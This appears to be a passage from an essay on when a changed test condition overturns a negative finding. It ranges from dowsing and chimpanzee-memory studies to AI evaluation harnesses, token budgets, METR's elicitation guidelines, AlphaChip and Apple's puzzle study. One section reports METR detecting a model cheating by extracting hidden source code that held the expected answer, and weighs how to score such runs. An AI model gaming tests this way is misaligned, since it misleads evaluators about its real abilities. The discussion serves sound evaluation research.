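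The eight successful returns show that the aircraft had enough height to reach a runway, but not that a crew who had to work out what was wrong could have reached one. Even the pilots who knew what would happen failed in nearly half their runs, and Sullenberger pointed out that turning back would have left him with no other option. The NTSB concluded that ditching gave the best chance of a survivable accident, which could be true even if a return was possible.

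Investigators also used the simulator to test the ditching. The A320 was certified on the assumption that it would meet the water on a path half a degree below horizontal. In 11 of 12 usable runs, the pilots came down more steeply, at between 1.5 and 3.6 degrees. Sullenberger's angle had been 3.4 degrees. In the remaining run, an Airbus test pilot achieved 0.2 degrees by approaching fast, levelling off a few feet above the water and letting the speed fall away. His run showed that the aircraft could descend that gently, whereas the other 11 alone could easily have led investigators to conclude that it couldn't. But his success gives little reason to expect the same of an airline crew in an emergency.

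### What practice changed

The simulator pilots had an advantage that Sullenberger lacked. In a well-known comparison between people and a chimpanzee, the people had the disadvantage.

In *Working memory of numerals in chimpanzees* (2007), Sana Inoue and Tetsuro Matsuzawa described a young chimpanzee called Ayumu who had learned to touch the numerals 1 to 9 on a screen in order. In the hardest test, five numerals appeared briefly before white squares covered them, and he had to touch the squares in the order of the hidden numerals. When the numerals stayed up for 650 milliseconds, he and a group of university students were both right about 80% of the time. At 210 milliseconds, which is too short to look around the screen, Ayumu still scored about 80%, while the students fell to about 40%.

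Inoue and Matsuzawa concluded that young chimpanzees can have a better memory for this kind of material than human adults. But Ayumu had trained extensively on such tasks and the students hadn't. In *Memory for the order of briefly presented numerals in humans as a function of practice* (2009), Alan Silberberg and David Kearns gave two people practice at the task, and both reached Ayumu's level of accuracy. Peter Cook and Margaret Wilson came to a similar conclusion with trained volunteers in *Do chimpanzees have better spatial working memory than humans?* (2010).

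Two people are enough to refute the claim that human memory can't match Ayumu's, though far too few to estimate how well the average person would do after training. The students' scores still show that people do much worse than Ayumu without practice. The later studies don't make his performance ordinary, since people might need more or less practice than a chimpanzee to match it, and might use a different method. Lampinen found the same mismatch in training when people were compared with language models, except that there the people were the ones who had been trained.

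### Dowsers in Kassel

Silberberg and Kearns could name the condition that differed, change it and see what happened. Dowsers, who claim to detect underground water with a forked stick or a rod, also tend to blame the conditions when they fail. In 1990 a German sceptics' organisation, the GWUP, held a test in Kassel that made it much harder for them to do so.

About thirty dowsers took part. The organisers had buried a plastic pipe half a metre under a field and marked its course on the surface, so the dowsers only had to say whether water was flowing through it. They agreed beforehand that the test was fair, and they expected to be right every time or almost every time. Each dowser first did trials knowing whether the water was on, to check that the rod responded as usual. In the blind trials that followed, their answers were no better than guesses.

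The open trials let the testers answer excuses that nobody has thought of yet. If a dowser says afterwards that the pipe was too shallow or that a nearby power cable interfered, the testers can reply that both were there during the open trials, when the rod seemed to work. The open trials aren't a full positive control, because no dowser of proven ability is available to test. But the only obvious difference between the two sets of trials is that the dowsers knew the answer in the open ones. The simplest explanation is that this knowledge led them to move the rod with small hand movements they didn't notice.

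A dowser could still reply that blind testing itself suppresses the ability. Dowsing would then work only for people who already know where the water is, so it would be no use for finding water.

The test was strong evidence against the ability these dowsers had promised to show. It was weaker evidence against a slight ability, because detecting a small effect takes many more trials. A dowser who was right 55% of the time would need about 600 yes-or-no trials to have an 80% chance of getting a statistically significant result. But nobody in Kassel had claimed to be right 55% of the time, and a dowser who claimed this after the test would be giving up the original claim.

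### One remarkable memory

In *The detailed texture of eidetic images* (1970), Charles Stromeyer and Joseph Psotka reported an extraordinary case of eidetic memory, the ability to keep seeing a picture in detail after it has gone. Their subject, whom they called Elizabeth, was an artist who taught at Harvard.

They tested Elizabeth with pairs of patterns made of 10,000 random dots. Either pattern alone looks like noise, but when each eye sees a different one at the same time, a shape stands out in depth. Elizabeth looked at the first pattern with one eye. A day later she looked at the second with the other eye, recalled the first, and reported seeing the shape. She could hardly have guessed the shape or worked it out from a verbal description, so if the report is accurate, she must have remembered the positions of thousands of dots.

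John Merritt later looked for someone else who could do this, and published the results in 1979 as *None in a million*. He had dot patterns printed in newspapers and magazines and estimated that a million readers tried the test. Thirty wrote in with the right answer. He visited fifteen of them, and none could do it while he watched.

If a million people had taken a perfect test and all had failed, the rule for zero events would put the highest plausible rate at 3 in a million. That rate would still have allowed for more than 600 people like Elizabeth in the United States of the late 1970s. The real test was weaker because the million is an estimate, nobody knows how carefully the readers tried, and half of those who sent in the right answer didn't get a visit. Merritt also had no way to check that somebody with Elizabeth's memory could pass using patterns in a newspaper.

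The search does make her case harder to believe, though indirectly. The rarer the ability is, the more surprising it is that two psychologists happened to meet someone with it, and the more seriously we should consider that something went wrong in their experiment. But a search among other people can't show much more than that. The obvious next step was to test Elizabeth again in another laboratory, with new patterns and different experimenters. Failure there would have been far stronger evidence against her ability than a million failures by readers, because the performer would have been the same. No such retest appears to have been published, and her case still depends on the original report.

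### Giving the experts the conditions they asked for

Psychologists whose findings fail to replicate often say that the new experimenters did the study badly. This could well be true, but the same explanation could be used to dismiss any failed replication, as it was for years with the studies of elderly priming. *Many Labs 5*, by Charles Ebersole and colleagues (2020), tested the explanation directly.

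An earlier project had repeated 100 published psychology studies, and most of the repeats had failed to give a significant result. The original researchers had objected to some of the designs before anyone collected data. Ebersole and colleagues chose ten of these disputed repeats, only one of which had given a significant result. They revised the procedures and sent them to experts for formal review. Several laboratories then ran both the earlier and revised versions to test whether the changes helped. The median study had about 1,280 participants, which also addressed the complaint that the earlier repeats had been too small.

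The expert review made almost no difference. The researchers measured effects as correlations, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The median correlation was 0.37 in the original studies, 0.04 with the earlier procedures and 0.05 with the revised ones. A correlation of 0.37 accounts for about 14% of the variation between people, and one of 0.05 for about 0.25%.

This doesn't prove that the original effects never occurred. The reviewers could correct only the faults they knew about, and a study can depend on its time and place in ways that nobody has recognised. The ten studies were also a selected group, so we can't infer from them how often better procedures would help elsewhere in psychology. But experts had named particular faults, other people had corrected them, and the effects were still very small. Anyone who still defends the original results needs a different explanation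 from their first one.

### When an appeal to conditions is fair

Anyone who blames a failed attempt on the conditions should identify a specific difference. "The students hadn't practised" does this and implies that practice would raise their scores, whereas "the atmosphere was wrong" would fit any result. The difference should also account for the failure, which the four swimmers' goggles didn't.

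It is better to state the conditions in advance, as the dowsers did and as the psychologists did when they objected to the designs, because people who already know the result can search through that day's events until they find something to blame. A later objection can still be fair if it predicts the result of a new test. The criticism of the Ayumu comparison came after the students had failed but before Silberberg and Kearns trained anyone, and the training could have turned out to make no difference.

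The appeal must therefore be testable, and whoever makes it should be willing to say which result would count against it. A fair test restores what was missing without adding other help. The simulator pilots who turned back to LaGuardia had the right aircraft, weight and wind, but they also knew things the real crew couldn't have known, so their landings were a poor guide to what the crew could have done.

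Finally, the result has to support the appeal. The psychologists' objections to the earlier repeats were specific, testable and made in advance. They were reasonable and worth checking with a large study, but they turned out to explain very little. The appeal to practice did explain the students' scores. Before the tests, nobody could have told which of the two would succeed from how sensible they sounded.

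Sometimes nobody can run the test, because the performer has died or won't take part. A plausible difference in conditions then weakens the case against the feat without adding evidence for it. If newspaper readers were poor substitutes for Elizabeth, we learn little about her from Merritt's search, and we still have to decide how far to trust one report from one laboratory.

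## How an AI model's results change with the test conditions

Language models, unlike Elizabeth, are often retested. Some models that had failed almost completely did almost perfectly when testers changed one condition. The cause of such a reversal determines what it proves.

### GPT-3 and the nonsense questions

In 2020 Kevin Lacker gave GPT-3 an informal question-and-answer test. It did well on simple facts, such as who was president of the United States in 1955, but it also answered questions that made no sense. Its answers included that the sun has one eye and that it takes two rainbows to jump from Hawaii to seventeen. A reader could have concluded from these answers that GPT-3 couldn't tell sense from nonsense.

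Nick Cammarata of OpenAI blamed the prompt for GPT-3's serious answers to nonsense questions. He pointed out that GPT-3 continues a conversation with what the AI in it would be likely to say, whether or not that is correct. He added an introduction about a "brilliant AI" that answers normal questions and replies "yo be real" to nonsense, along with two examples of nonsense questions. GPT-3 then began to reject such questions. It had earlier answered that there are three bonks in a quoit, but now the most likely first word of its reply was "yo", at 36%, about twice the probability of the next most likely word.

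*Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense* describes a longer test by another user, with more examples in the prompt. GPT-3 rejected 14 of 15 nonsense questions, and the one it missed, about the volume of a square, would fool many people. Lacker's results therefore did not show that GPT-3 was unable to identify nonsense.

The user also asked sensible questions, because a model that replied "yo be real" to everything would have scored 15 out of 15 on the nonsense questions. GPT-3 rejected a sensible question about how a computer hard drive works. The user noticed that both "how" questions in the prompt were nonsense, added two sensible ones, and got a proper answer. GPT-3 then accepted 24 of 26 sensible questions, not counting those that nobody could answer, such as what Cleopatra had for breakfast on a particular day.

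GPT-3 did much worse when a sensible question resembled the nonsense in the prompt. One nonsense example asked where rocks learn to play the piano, and GPT-3 also rejected a question about where people learn to play it. It rejected six of eight such lookalikes, or 75%, though this is only a rough figure because the eight questions came from someone looking for mistakes. GPT-3 rejected 93% of the nonsense and only 8% of ordinary sensible questions, so a rejection was good evidence for telling those two apart, but it was almost useless for telling nonsense from lookalikes.

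Davis (2022) suspected that GPT-3 was separating ordinary questions from unusual ones, not meaningful questions from meaningless ones. He asked it about 25 questions, most of them odd but sensible, and gave it a third possible reply, "I don't know", for sensible questions it couldn't answer. GPT-3 still replied "yo be real", the reply meant for nonsense, when he asked whether there are any Dutch landscape paintings within a mile of a hot dog stand. It replied "I don't know" when he asked whether anyone in Minneapolis plays the clarinet. Davis judged that GPT-3 told the three kinds of question apart better than chance, but not reliably.

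A success therefore needs a control too. The nonsense questions needed a negative control, a case in which the response that looks like success would be wrong. Davis's result is also limited because he used only two prompts, and a better one might have succeeded.

### What the harness lets a model remember

A harness controls how much of its earlier work a model can still see. In September 2026, this changed a model's score by 37 percentage points on ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation. Players get no instructions and have to discover the rules and the goal by trying things. People can solve all the games. The score depends on whether the player finishes and on how many actions the player needs compared with people.

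According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, OpenAI's model scored 62.7% in the Standard harness and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness. In the Standard harness, the model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning from one request to the next, and when the conversation grows long, it replaces the earlier part with a summary (compaction).

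*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), which OpenAI had published two months earlier, explains why this matters. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored only 7.8%. The harness discarded its reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also began dropping the oldest moves. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and turned on compaction, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth of the output. OpenAI has an interest in high scores, but ARC Prize later found a gap in the same direction in its own runs with Astra.

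ARC Prize also varied the reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

In the Standard harness, Astra's score rose from 17.5% at low effort to 62.7% at maximum effort, while effort made almost no difference in the other harness. A tester who had only the Standard harness could easily have mistaken 62.7% for the limit of what Astra can do.

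ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies through the same minimal interface, and thinks a truly general AI should be able to solve the games that way. The Provider Adapter score measures how well a model does with the memory features its developer built for it. Human players remember why they made their last move, so the Provider Adapter comes closer to the conditions they played under. Its score therefore matters more for a claim that Astra can't match people at unfamiliar games.

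Comparing scores across the two harnesses is misleading. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many people compared Astra's 99.9% on the Provider Adapter harness with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% on the Standard harness, as TNW itself had in earlier coverage. Astra scored 62.7% on the Standard harness. But TNW's headline overstates the harness's role, because the Provider Adapter kept what the model had worked out and added no knowledge of the games.

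ARC Prize also ran Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, where it could write and run code. Astra built maze solvers and other small tools for each game. People had no such help, so ARC Prize treats those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

### Attempts, tools and effort

In 2024 Meta published CyberSecEval 2, a set of computer-security tests for language models, and concluded from the low scores that the models in their present state were unlikely to disrupt cyber attack and defence. A few months later, Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security team Project Zero, raised the best score on one group of these tests from 5% to 100%. They did this with OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, although people sometimes describe it as a result about Meta's model.

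In these tests, the model had to find an input that would overflow a program's memory and make it print a score it could not normally print. Meta's version showed the model the program's whole source code and accepted only an answer, with no reasoning. Glazunov and Brand thought this unrealistically difficult, since security researchers form a guess, try it and correct it. They built a harness called Naptime, which gave a model up to 16 steps to reason at length, browse the code, run Python scripts and watch the program in a debugger. They also repeated Meta's original test with more attempts, so we can separate the effect of extra attempts from the effect of the harness.

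| GPT-4 Turbo's score out of 1 | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's prompt | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| Naptime | 0.71 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Extra attempts alone helped fairly little. All the successes with Meta's prompt were partial, earning half marks for an input of roughly the right length, so Glazunov and Brand expected the score from repeated attempts with it to level off at about 0.50. The tools and the room to reason accounted for most of the improvement, and extra attempts then raised the score from 0.71 to 1.00.

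Among the weaker models, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored only 0.21 after 20 attempts in Naptime, compared with 0.19 without it. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 0.26, but its score rose to 0.72 when Glazunov and Brand added a sentence to the prompt telling it to find a vulnerability and exploit it. The original prompt had not stated this goal, which the stronger models had apparently inferred.

On another group of tests, in which the model had to crash a program, some of the improvement came from a flaw in the tests. GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.76 after 20 attempts in Naptime, but Glazunov and Brand then found that some of the programs would crash on almost any unexpected character, which was much easier than the intended solution. Without that flaw, the score fell to 0.55.

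Meta's tests couldn't support its conclusion, because the models failed under conditions no attacker would accept. The conclusion may still have been right. Glazunov and Brand themselves thought the tools needed substantial progress before they would affect security researchers' daily work, because every test program contained a bug, whereas real work involves finding where to look in a large system.

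A gap between the results of Anthropic and METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, is harder to explain. Both used RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research tasks, where 0 is the score of the starting solution given to the model and 1 is the score of a human expert's solution. Anthropic's report on Claude 3.7 Sonnet gives an average of 0.2386 on four of these tasks, which Anthropic had modified. In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025), Zach Stein-Perlman compares the scores of the model's predecessor. Anthropic got 0.21, while METR had earlier got 0.51 on the same tasks.

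The difference between the two testers was therefore about ten times the difference between the two models. Stein-Perlman takes this as a sign that Anthropic's elicitation was worse, though he allows that there may be a good reason for it. Anthropic warns that its infrastructure differed from METR's and that the scores aren't directly comparable. Neither Stein-Perlman nor Anthropic identifies which difference mattered, so the comparison shows that test conditions can have a large effect, but not how. Even 0.51 is only about halfway to the expert's solution, so a better test might still have supported Anthropic's conclusion that the newer model fell well below human performance, though by a smaller margin.

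The number of attempts is one possible cause. Stein-Perlman says that Anthropic and OpenAI gave models a single attempt at tasks like these. Google DeepMind initially did the same on its one test of AI research, and the score was about 0.15. When it recalculated the score to allow several attempts, the score rose to about 0.72. Allowing several attempts is fair if users can tell which result is best, as they often can when the aim is to make a program run faster, but it would be misleading for work where a bad result looks as good as a good one.

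### How far a budget reaches

*Benchmarks as Software* (2026) found that more than half of all failed trials on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that models carry out by typing commands, had hit the time limit. The share was 68% in one harness and 18% in another. At the default limit, OpenAI's models did much better in the company's own harness, Codex, than in a generic one, but most of that gap closed when the models had more time. The generic harness's main disadvantage was that it was slower. A few smaller models also improved with more time but levelled off at a lower score, which is better evidence of a real limit on their ability than their scores at the default setting.

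A model's score can also depend on how many tokens it is allowed to use. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested up to 12 models on seven sets of tasks, mostly at AISI. They allowed between 5 million and 100 million tokens per attempt, far more than usual, and summarised earlier work when it grew too long for the model to read at once. On the five sets outside computer security, a model could submit up to 999 answers to each task. When AISI raised the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens, scores on software engineering tasks rose by about 25%.

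AISI had seen the same pattern in security tasks. In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, its joint study with the security company Irregular, models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. An attacker could afford the larger budget, since a run cost about $10 on average and at most $60.

Success rose by about the same amount each time the token budget doubled. If going from 10 million tokens to 20 million adds three percentage points, adding the next three takes another 20 million tokens, and the three after that take another 40 million. In separate tests on two simulated networks, AISI found no plateau even at 100 million tokens, where models got up to 59% further than at 10 million.

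The token budget also affects estimates of a model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would take. For the best recent models on AISI's security tasks, the horizon at an 80% success rate was roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. Newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones, so a test with a fixed budget tends to become less sensitive as models improve.

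More tokens help because a model can use them to check its work, find a mistake and try again. This works best when the task reveals mistakes, as when a program won't run. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations where the model gets no feedback on its advice, every model's score levelled off within the usual token budget.

McFadyen and colleagues ran each non-security task with and without feedback. With feedback, the model learned after each submission whether it was right. Without it, the model learned only that its answer had been saved. Feedback helped most on a set of difficult academic questions and on one of the software sets. Results with feedback are a good guide to what a hacker could do, because a hacker knows when a break-in has worked. They are a poorer guide to what a student could get from a model, because a student who needs to ask doesn't already know which answers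 are right.

A plateau can also come from a model's training. *Budget Internalization* (2026) compares models before and after training with a cap on answer length. On competition mathematics, a version of the Qwen model trained with a 4,000-token cap scored 34.8 percentage points higher than the original when both were limited to 4,000 tokens, but 30.2 points lower when the limit was 64,000. The trained models usually stopped after a few thousand tokens even when allowed more, while most of the originals kept working for much longer. Someone who tested only the trained version might have concluded that working longer doesn't help with these problems.

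Whether a tight budget is a flaw depends on what the test is meant to measure. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) distinguishes two cases. If the test is meant to measure a model's general ability to carry out cyberattacks, a budget that stops the model early makes the result invalid. If it is meant to measure one model in one harness with one budget, the result may be valid, but it doesn't show what would happen with a larger budget.

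### One set of runs, three time horizons

In all the cases so far, somebody changed what the model could see or do. Results can also change when the same runs are scored differently. In June 2026, METR (2026) published three estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, this time at a 50% success rate. They were 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours.

The estimates differed because METR treated cheating in three ways. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test or using a method the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested in the same harness.

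METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave an estimate of 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval from 5 to 40. Counting it as success gave more than 270 hours, well beyond what METR's tasks can reliably measure. When METR discarded the runs with cheating, it had no data left for several of its most informative long tasks, and the estimate was 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400.

A run in which the model found the answer in a hidden file is very weak evidence about whether it could have done the task honestly. Counting the run as a failure assumes the model would have failed without the file, and counting it as a success treats finding the file as equivalent to doing the work. Discarding the run avoids both assumptions, but the model may have cheated mostly on the tasks it found hardest, so the remaining runs could overstate its ability. It would be better to remove the file and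 run the task again.

METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research, which is a negative capability claim. It based that conclusion on other test scores OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, so the claim depends on how good that evidence is.

### Spurious and real failures

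In its guidelines for elicitation, METR proposes a way for testers to decide which failures to correct. A failure is "spurious" if it is unrelated to the underlying capability and has an easy fix that would work on almost any task. Examples are a bug that cuts off the instructions, a refusal on ethical grounds, or a model submitting its answer without checking it despite having plenty of tokens left. A "real" failure has no obvious fix, as when a model misunderstands a difficult technical idea. METR also recognises trade-offs, where a fix for one task would cause trouble on others. For example, a model may run out of tokens because it checks every step too carefully, but another task might require that care.

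The tester first works on a set of practice tasks, fixing what can be fixed, and then runs the actual test. Real failures in that test count as failures. The tester must correct spurious ones by fixing the problem and rerunning the task, patching the mistake and letting the model continue from there, or counting the run as a success.

A tester who fixes an error in a model's run may credit the model with the tester's own work. The risk is smallest when the model runs the whole task again, because it still has to do everything itself. It is largest when the tester counts an unfinished run as a success, because nobody has seen the model do the remaining steps. If a model fails at the third step of a ten-step task because of a formatting error, and has a 90% chance of completing each of the seven later steps, it would finish only about 48% of the time with the error fixed. The problem is even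 worse if the fix contains a hint about the task.

METR's guidelines reduce this risk. To count as spurious, a failure of disposition, such as laziness or a needless refusal, should be one that an attentive person could spot and correct without expert knowledge, and it should recur in the same direction. An outsider should be able to check from the records how the tester classified each failed run. The guidelines are stricter about discounting successes. A tester who suspects that a task was too easy may alter it and run it again only if there is a clear bug or people also find the task easier than they originally did. Otherwise a developer who wanted a low score could explain away the successes.

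The guidelines include no notice of revision. They still suggest GPT-4 as a reference model for checking the procedure and lack a figure that METR planned to add after a full trial. METR calls its recommendations informed guesses, and had not confirmed by experiment that the kinds of failure are distinct.

The ARC-AGI-3 results suggest that real failures aren't always distinct from easily fixed ones. METR counts it as a real failure when a model has trouble using information from earlier in a task or fitting everything important into what it can read at once. GPT-5.6 Sol seemed to have both problems until OpenAI changed two general settings. METR allows for this by saying that a real failure may come from an inadequate harness as well as from the model. Calling a failure real therefore means that the tester knows of no easy fix, which is a much weaker claim than that the model lacks the capability.

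METR asks testers to declare that they know of no easy way to improve the score dramatically, and suggests that ideally another team should try to improve it. If Meta had made such a declaration about CyberSecEval 2, Glazunov and Brand would have given Meta good reason to withdraw the declaration within months.

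## Disputed negative findings about AI systems

Glazunov and Brand showed within a few months that Meta's low scores came mostly from how it ran its tests. Other negative findings have stayed in dispute longer, because the two sides disagree about which conditions mattered or because outsiders can't recreate those conditions.

### Google's chip layouts

Chip designers place macros, which are large blocks such as memory arrays, before software fits the smaller parts around them. A good layout shortens the wires, saves power and lets the chip run faster. In June 2021, Google researchers reported in *Nature* that their system, later named AlphaChip, could in under six hours produce a layout comparable to or better than a human designer's on every key measure.

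AlphaChip uses reinforcement learning, improving through trial and reward. It places the macros one at a time on a grid, and another program then positions the smaller parts. The reward depends on the proxy cost, a quick estimate based on wire length, density and congestion, and the system learns to lower it. *Chip Placement with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), an early version of the *Nature* paper, compared the method with human designers, an academic program called RePlAce, and simulated annealing. Simulated annealing makes random changes to a layout and keeps those that help. Early in a run it also keeps some that hurt, so that it is less likely to get stuck.

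In 2023 *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, by Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, tested the version of the method that Google had released. Communications of the ACM quotes its conclusion that human experts and simulated annealing did better in most of the cases tested. IEEE Spectrum's *Ending an Ugly Chapter in Chip Design* gave a more favorable reading of the same results, that Google's method usually lost but was competitive, even though the experiments hadn't let it learn from other chips first.

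In *That Chip Has Sailed*, Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024) object mainly that the 2023 test left out pre-training, the practice on other designs that AlphaChip is meant to have before it meets a new one. For the main results in *Nature*, they had pre-trained it for 48 hours on 20 blocks of Google's own chips. On a public processor design called Ariane, a system without pre-training took 48 hours to approach the results that the pre-trained one produced in six. They compare the 2023 test to judging AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, without ever having shown it a game.

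Cheng and colleagues answered that Google hadn't published its pre-training scripts and that, according to Google's instructions for Ariane, training from scratch gave results at least as good as those in the paper. Goldie and colleagues replied that pre-training only means running the program on several examples, which the released code had always allowed.

The critics then repeated the experiment. In *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, which a journal accepted in December 2025, they go through the complaints one by one.

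| Complaint about the 2023 study | What the critics changed | What still differs |
|---|---|---|
| No pre-training | They started from the pre-trained version that Google released in August 2024, and also tried pre-training their own | Google's practice designs are private |
| 26 programs collecting experience, against Google's 512, and 8 graphics processors against 16 | 256 collectors and 8 processors, with longer runs | Both figures are half of Google's |
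| Training stopped too early | They doubled the training from 200 rounds to 400 and repeated runs that broke down | Some runs still broke down |
| Old 45 and 12 nanometre technology, when Google's chips were below 7 | They added 7 nanometre designs, including the only one Google has made public | Google's other designs are private |
| Rewritten parts of Google's program | They used Google's own program to score the layouts | Simulated annealing still searches with their rewritten version |
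| No peer review | The new paper went through two rounds of it | Nothing |

Cheng and colleagues list the remaining gap on every point as "None", which is too generous. But they defend the smaller computing budget well. In 2022 Google researchers recommended an eight-processor set-up and wrote that extra collectors mainly make training faster.

The public 7 nanometre design also served as a positive control. Google's published figures for it work out to a proxy cost of 0.787 (lower is better), and the critics got 0.761 with the pre-trained system. They could therefore make AlphaChip work at least as well as Google had, on one fairly small design. This avoids the experimenters' regress, because the critics could show that they had run AlphaChip properly even if it didn't beat simulated annealing. Simulated annealing scored 0.750 on the same design, with 14% less wire.

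On a larger processor design in 45 nanometre technology, AlphaChip used 47.8 metres of wire when trained from scratch and 33.2 metres when it started from Google's pre-trained version. Goldie and colleagues were right that leaving out pre-training had put their method at a disadvantage. Pre-training closed most of the gap with simulated annealing, but AlphaChip still used more wire than simulated annealing (28.9 metres), a human expert (25.9 metres) and a commercial program (23.1 metres).

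Across nine combinations of design and technology, simulated annealing gave shorter wires than pre-trained AlphaChip in seven and a lower proxy cost in six. AlphaChip did better on one measure of signal delays in six cases according to the text, but in five according to the figures in the table. Human experts beat AlphaChip on the final measures in five of the six cases with larger designs. The critics estimate that AlphaChip used about 24 times as much computing as simulated annealing on the 45 nanometre design.

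With pre-training, AlphaChip also trained successfully on two designs where training from scratch had broken down completely. Pre-training didn't speed up training on Ariane, though Google had reported that it did. One of the critics' complaints in 2023 was their finding that AlphaChip benefited from a rough layout produced by other software, but in the new tests this layout made almost no difference.

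Google's best argument is that it uses the method for its own AI chips, where it has a strong commercial reason to choose good layouts. Goldie and colleagues count 10 AlphaChip layouts in one generation of these chips, 15 in the next and 25 in the one after. They also say that another team at Google reproduced the *Nature* results before releasing the code. In a blind comparison in 2020 on 20 blocks, AlphaChip beat one commercial program by 13 to 4 and another by 15 to 1, with ties on the rest. Outsiders can't repeat the comparison because the designs are private, and Google didn't name the commercial programs because their licences prohibit public comparisons.

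Others have taken sides without running new tests. *Nature* investigated the paper and published an addendum in 2024, which Goldie and colleagues regard as a vindication. According to Data Center Dynamics' *Google DeepMind publishes paper refuting criticism of AI chip design platform AlphaChip*, an outside expert who had praised the work in *Nature* withdrew his commentary. Patrick Madden, a computer scientist who doubts Google's claims, told *Communications of the ACM* that Google could run the benchmarks itself and astonish everyone if AlphaChip works. Running them would settle the matter, at least for public designs.

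Everyone agrees that AlphaChip can lay out a chip, but there is disagreement about whether it does so better than the alternatives. A method can lose that comparison because an alternative has improved. For the new study, the critics strengthened their simulated annealing by periodically copying the best layouts and continuing from those. If this version beats AlphaChip, that doesn't show that Google's researchers misreported their 2021 comparison, since AlphaChip may have beaten a weaker version then.

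The failed reproduction is therefore good evidence that the released AlphaChip has no general advantage over well-run older methods on public designs. It is much weaker evidence about Google's private chips, which may differ in ways that suit the method. As of November 2025, Cheng and colleagues knew of no successful outside reproduction of the *Nature* claims. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) also faults AlphaChip for learning too little from each trial, but it tries to improve reinforcement learning for this task, so it evidently doesn't treat the approach as hopeless.

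### Apple's puzzles

In June 2025, Parshin Shojaee, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, about models that reason at length before they answer. They tested the models on four puzzles that they could make harder step by step. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2^n − 1 moves, so 7 disks take 127 moves and 10 take 1,023.

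The reasoning models did well up to a point, and then their accuracy fell to zero. Near that point they also began to reason less, though they had plenty of tokens left. Apple's strongest evidence was a further test in which the researchers put the solution method in the prompt. The models only had to follow it, but they still failed at about the same number of disks. Many readers concluded that such models can't really reason.

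Alex Lawsen replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which he wrote with Anthropic's Claude and later said had begun as a joke. One of its two serious objections concerned the river-crossing puzzle, in which pairs of people have to cross in a small boat under rules about who may be left with whom. Apple had counted the models' failures on versions with six or more pairs and a boat for three, which have no solution.

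Lawsen also objected that the models ran out of tokens because they had to write out every move. He estimated that the limit of 64,000 tokens would stop them at seven or eight disks, but he assumed that the text grows with the square of the number of moves. If each move takes about ten tokens, 10 disks need only about 10,000 tokens, and the list of moves first exceeds the limit at 13 disks. The models' accuracy had collapsed before then. Some models had stopped early and said that the full list would be too long, which is little evidence of whether they could have finished it.

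Performance can also collapse suddenly without a sudden loss of ability. A model that gets 99.9% of moves right would solve the puzzle with 7 disks in 88% of attempts, with 10 disks in 36%, and with 12 disks in fewer than 2%. Apple ran each puzzle 25 times, and 25 failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 11%.

Lawsen also asked models to write a program that would print the solution for 15 disks, and they did so easily. This shows that they could specify the method, but it is a weak reply to Apple, since many textbooks contain programs for the Tower of Hanoi and the models weren't carrying out the moves themselves.

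Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues addressed both faults in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025). When they used only river crossings that have a solution, models solved some with more than 100 pairs. Apple's crossings with six or more pairs had no solution, so failing them is not evidence that the models lacked a capability. But Apple also reported failures on solvable crossings. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, failed with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues also let models solve the Tower of Hanoi in stages to make the length of the answer less of an obstacle, but the models still began to fail at around eight disks.

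Later work looked at why long answers go wrong. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), Akshit Sinha and colleagues gave models a simple plan and everything they needed to carry it out. Models without extended reasoning made more mistakes when their input included their own earlier mistakes. Reasoning models largely avoided this problem, and GPT-5 carried out more than 1,000 steps. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), Elliot Meyerson and colleagues split a 20-disk Tower of Hanoi into single moves, asked a small model for each one separately, and chose between its answers by voting. Their system completed all 1,048,575 moves without an error. Because it used many model calls and a strategy supplied by its designers, the result doesn't show that one model could have solved the puzzle in a single answer.

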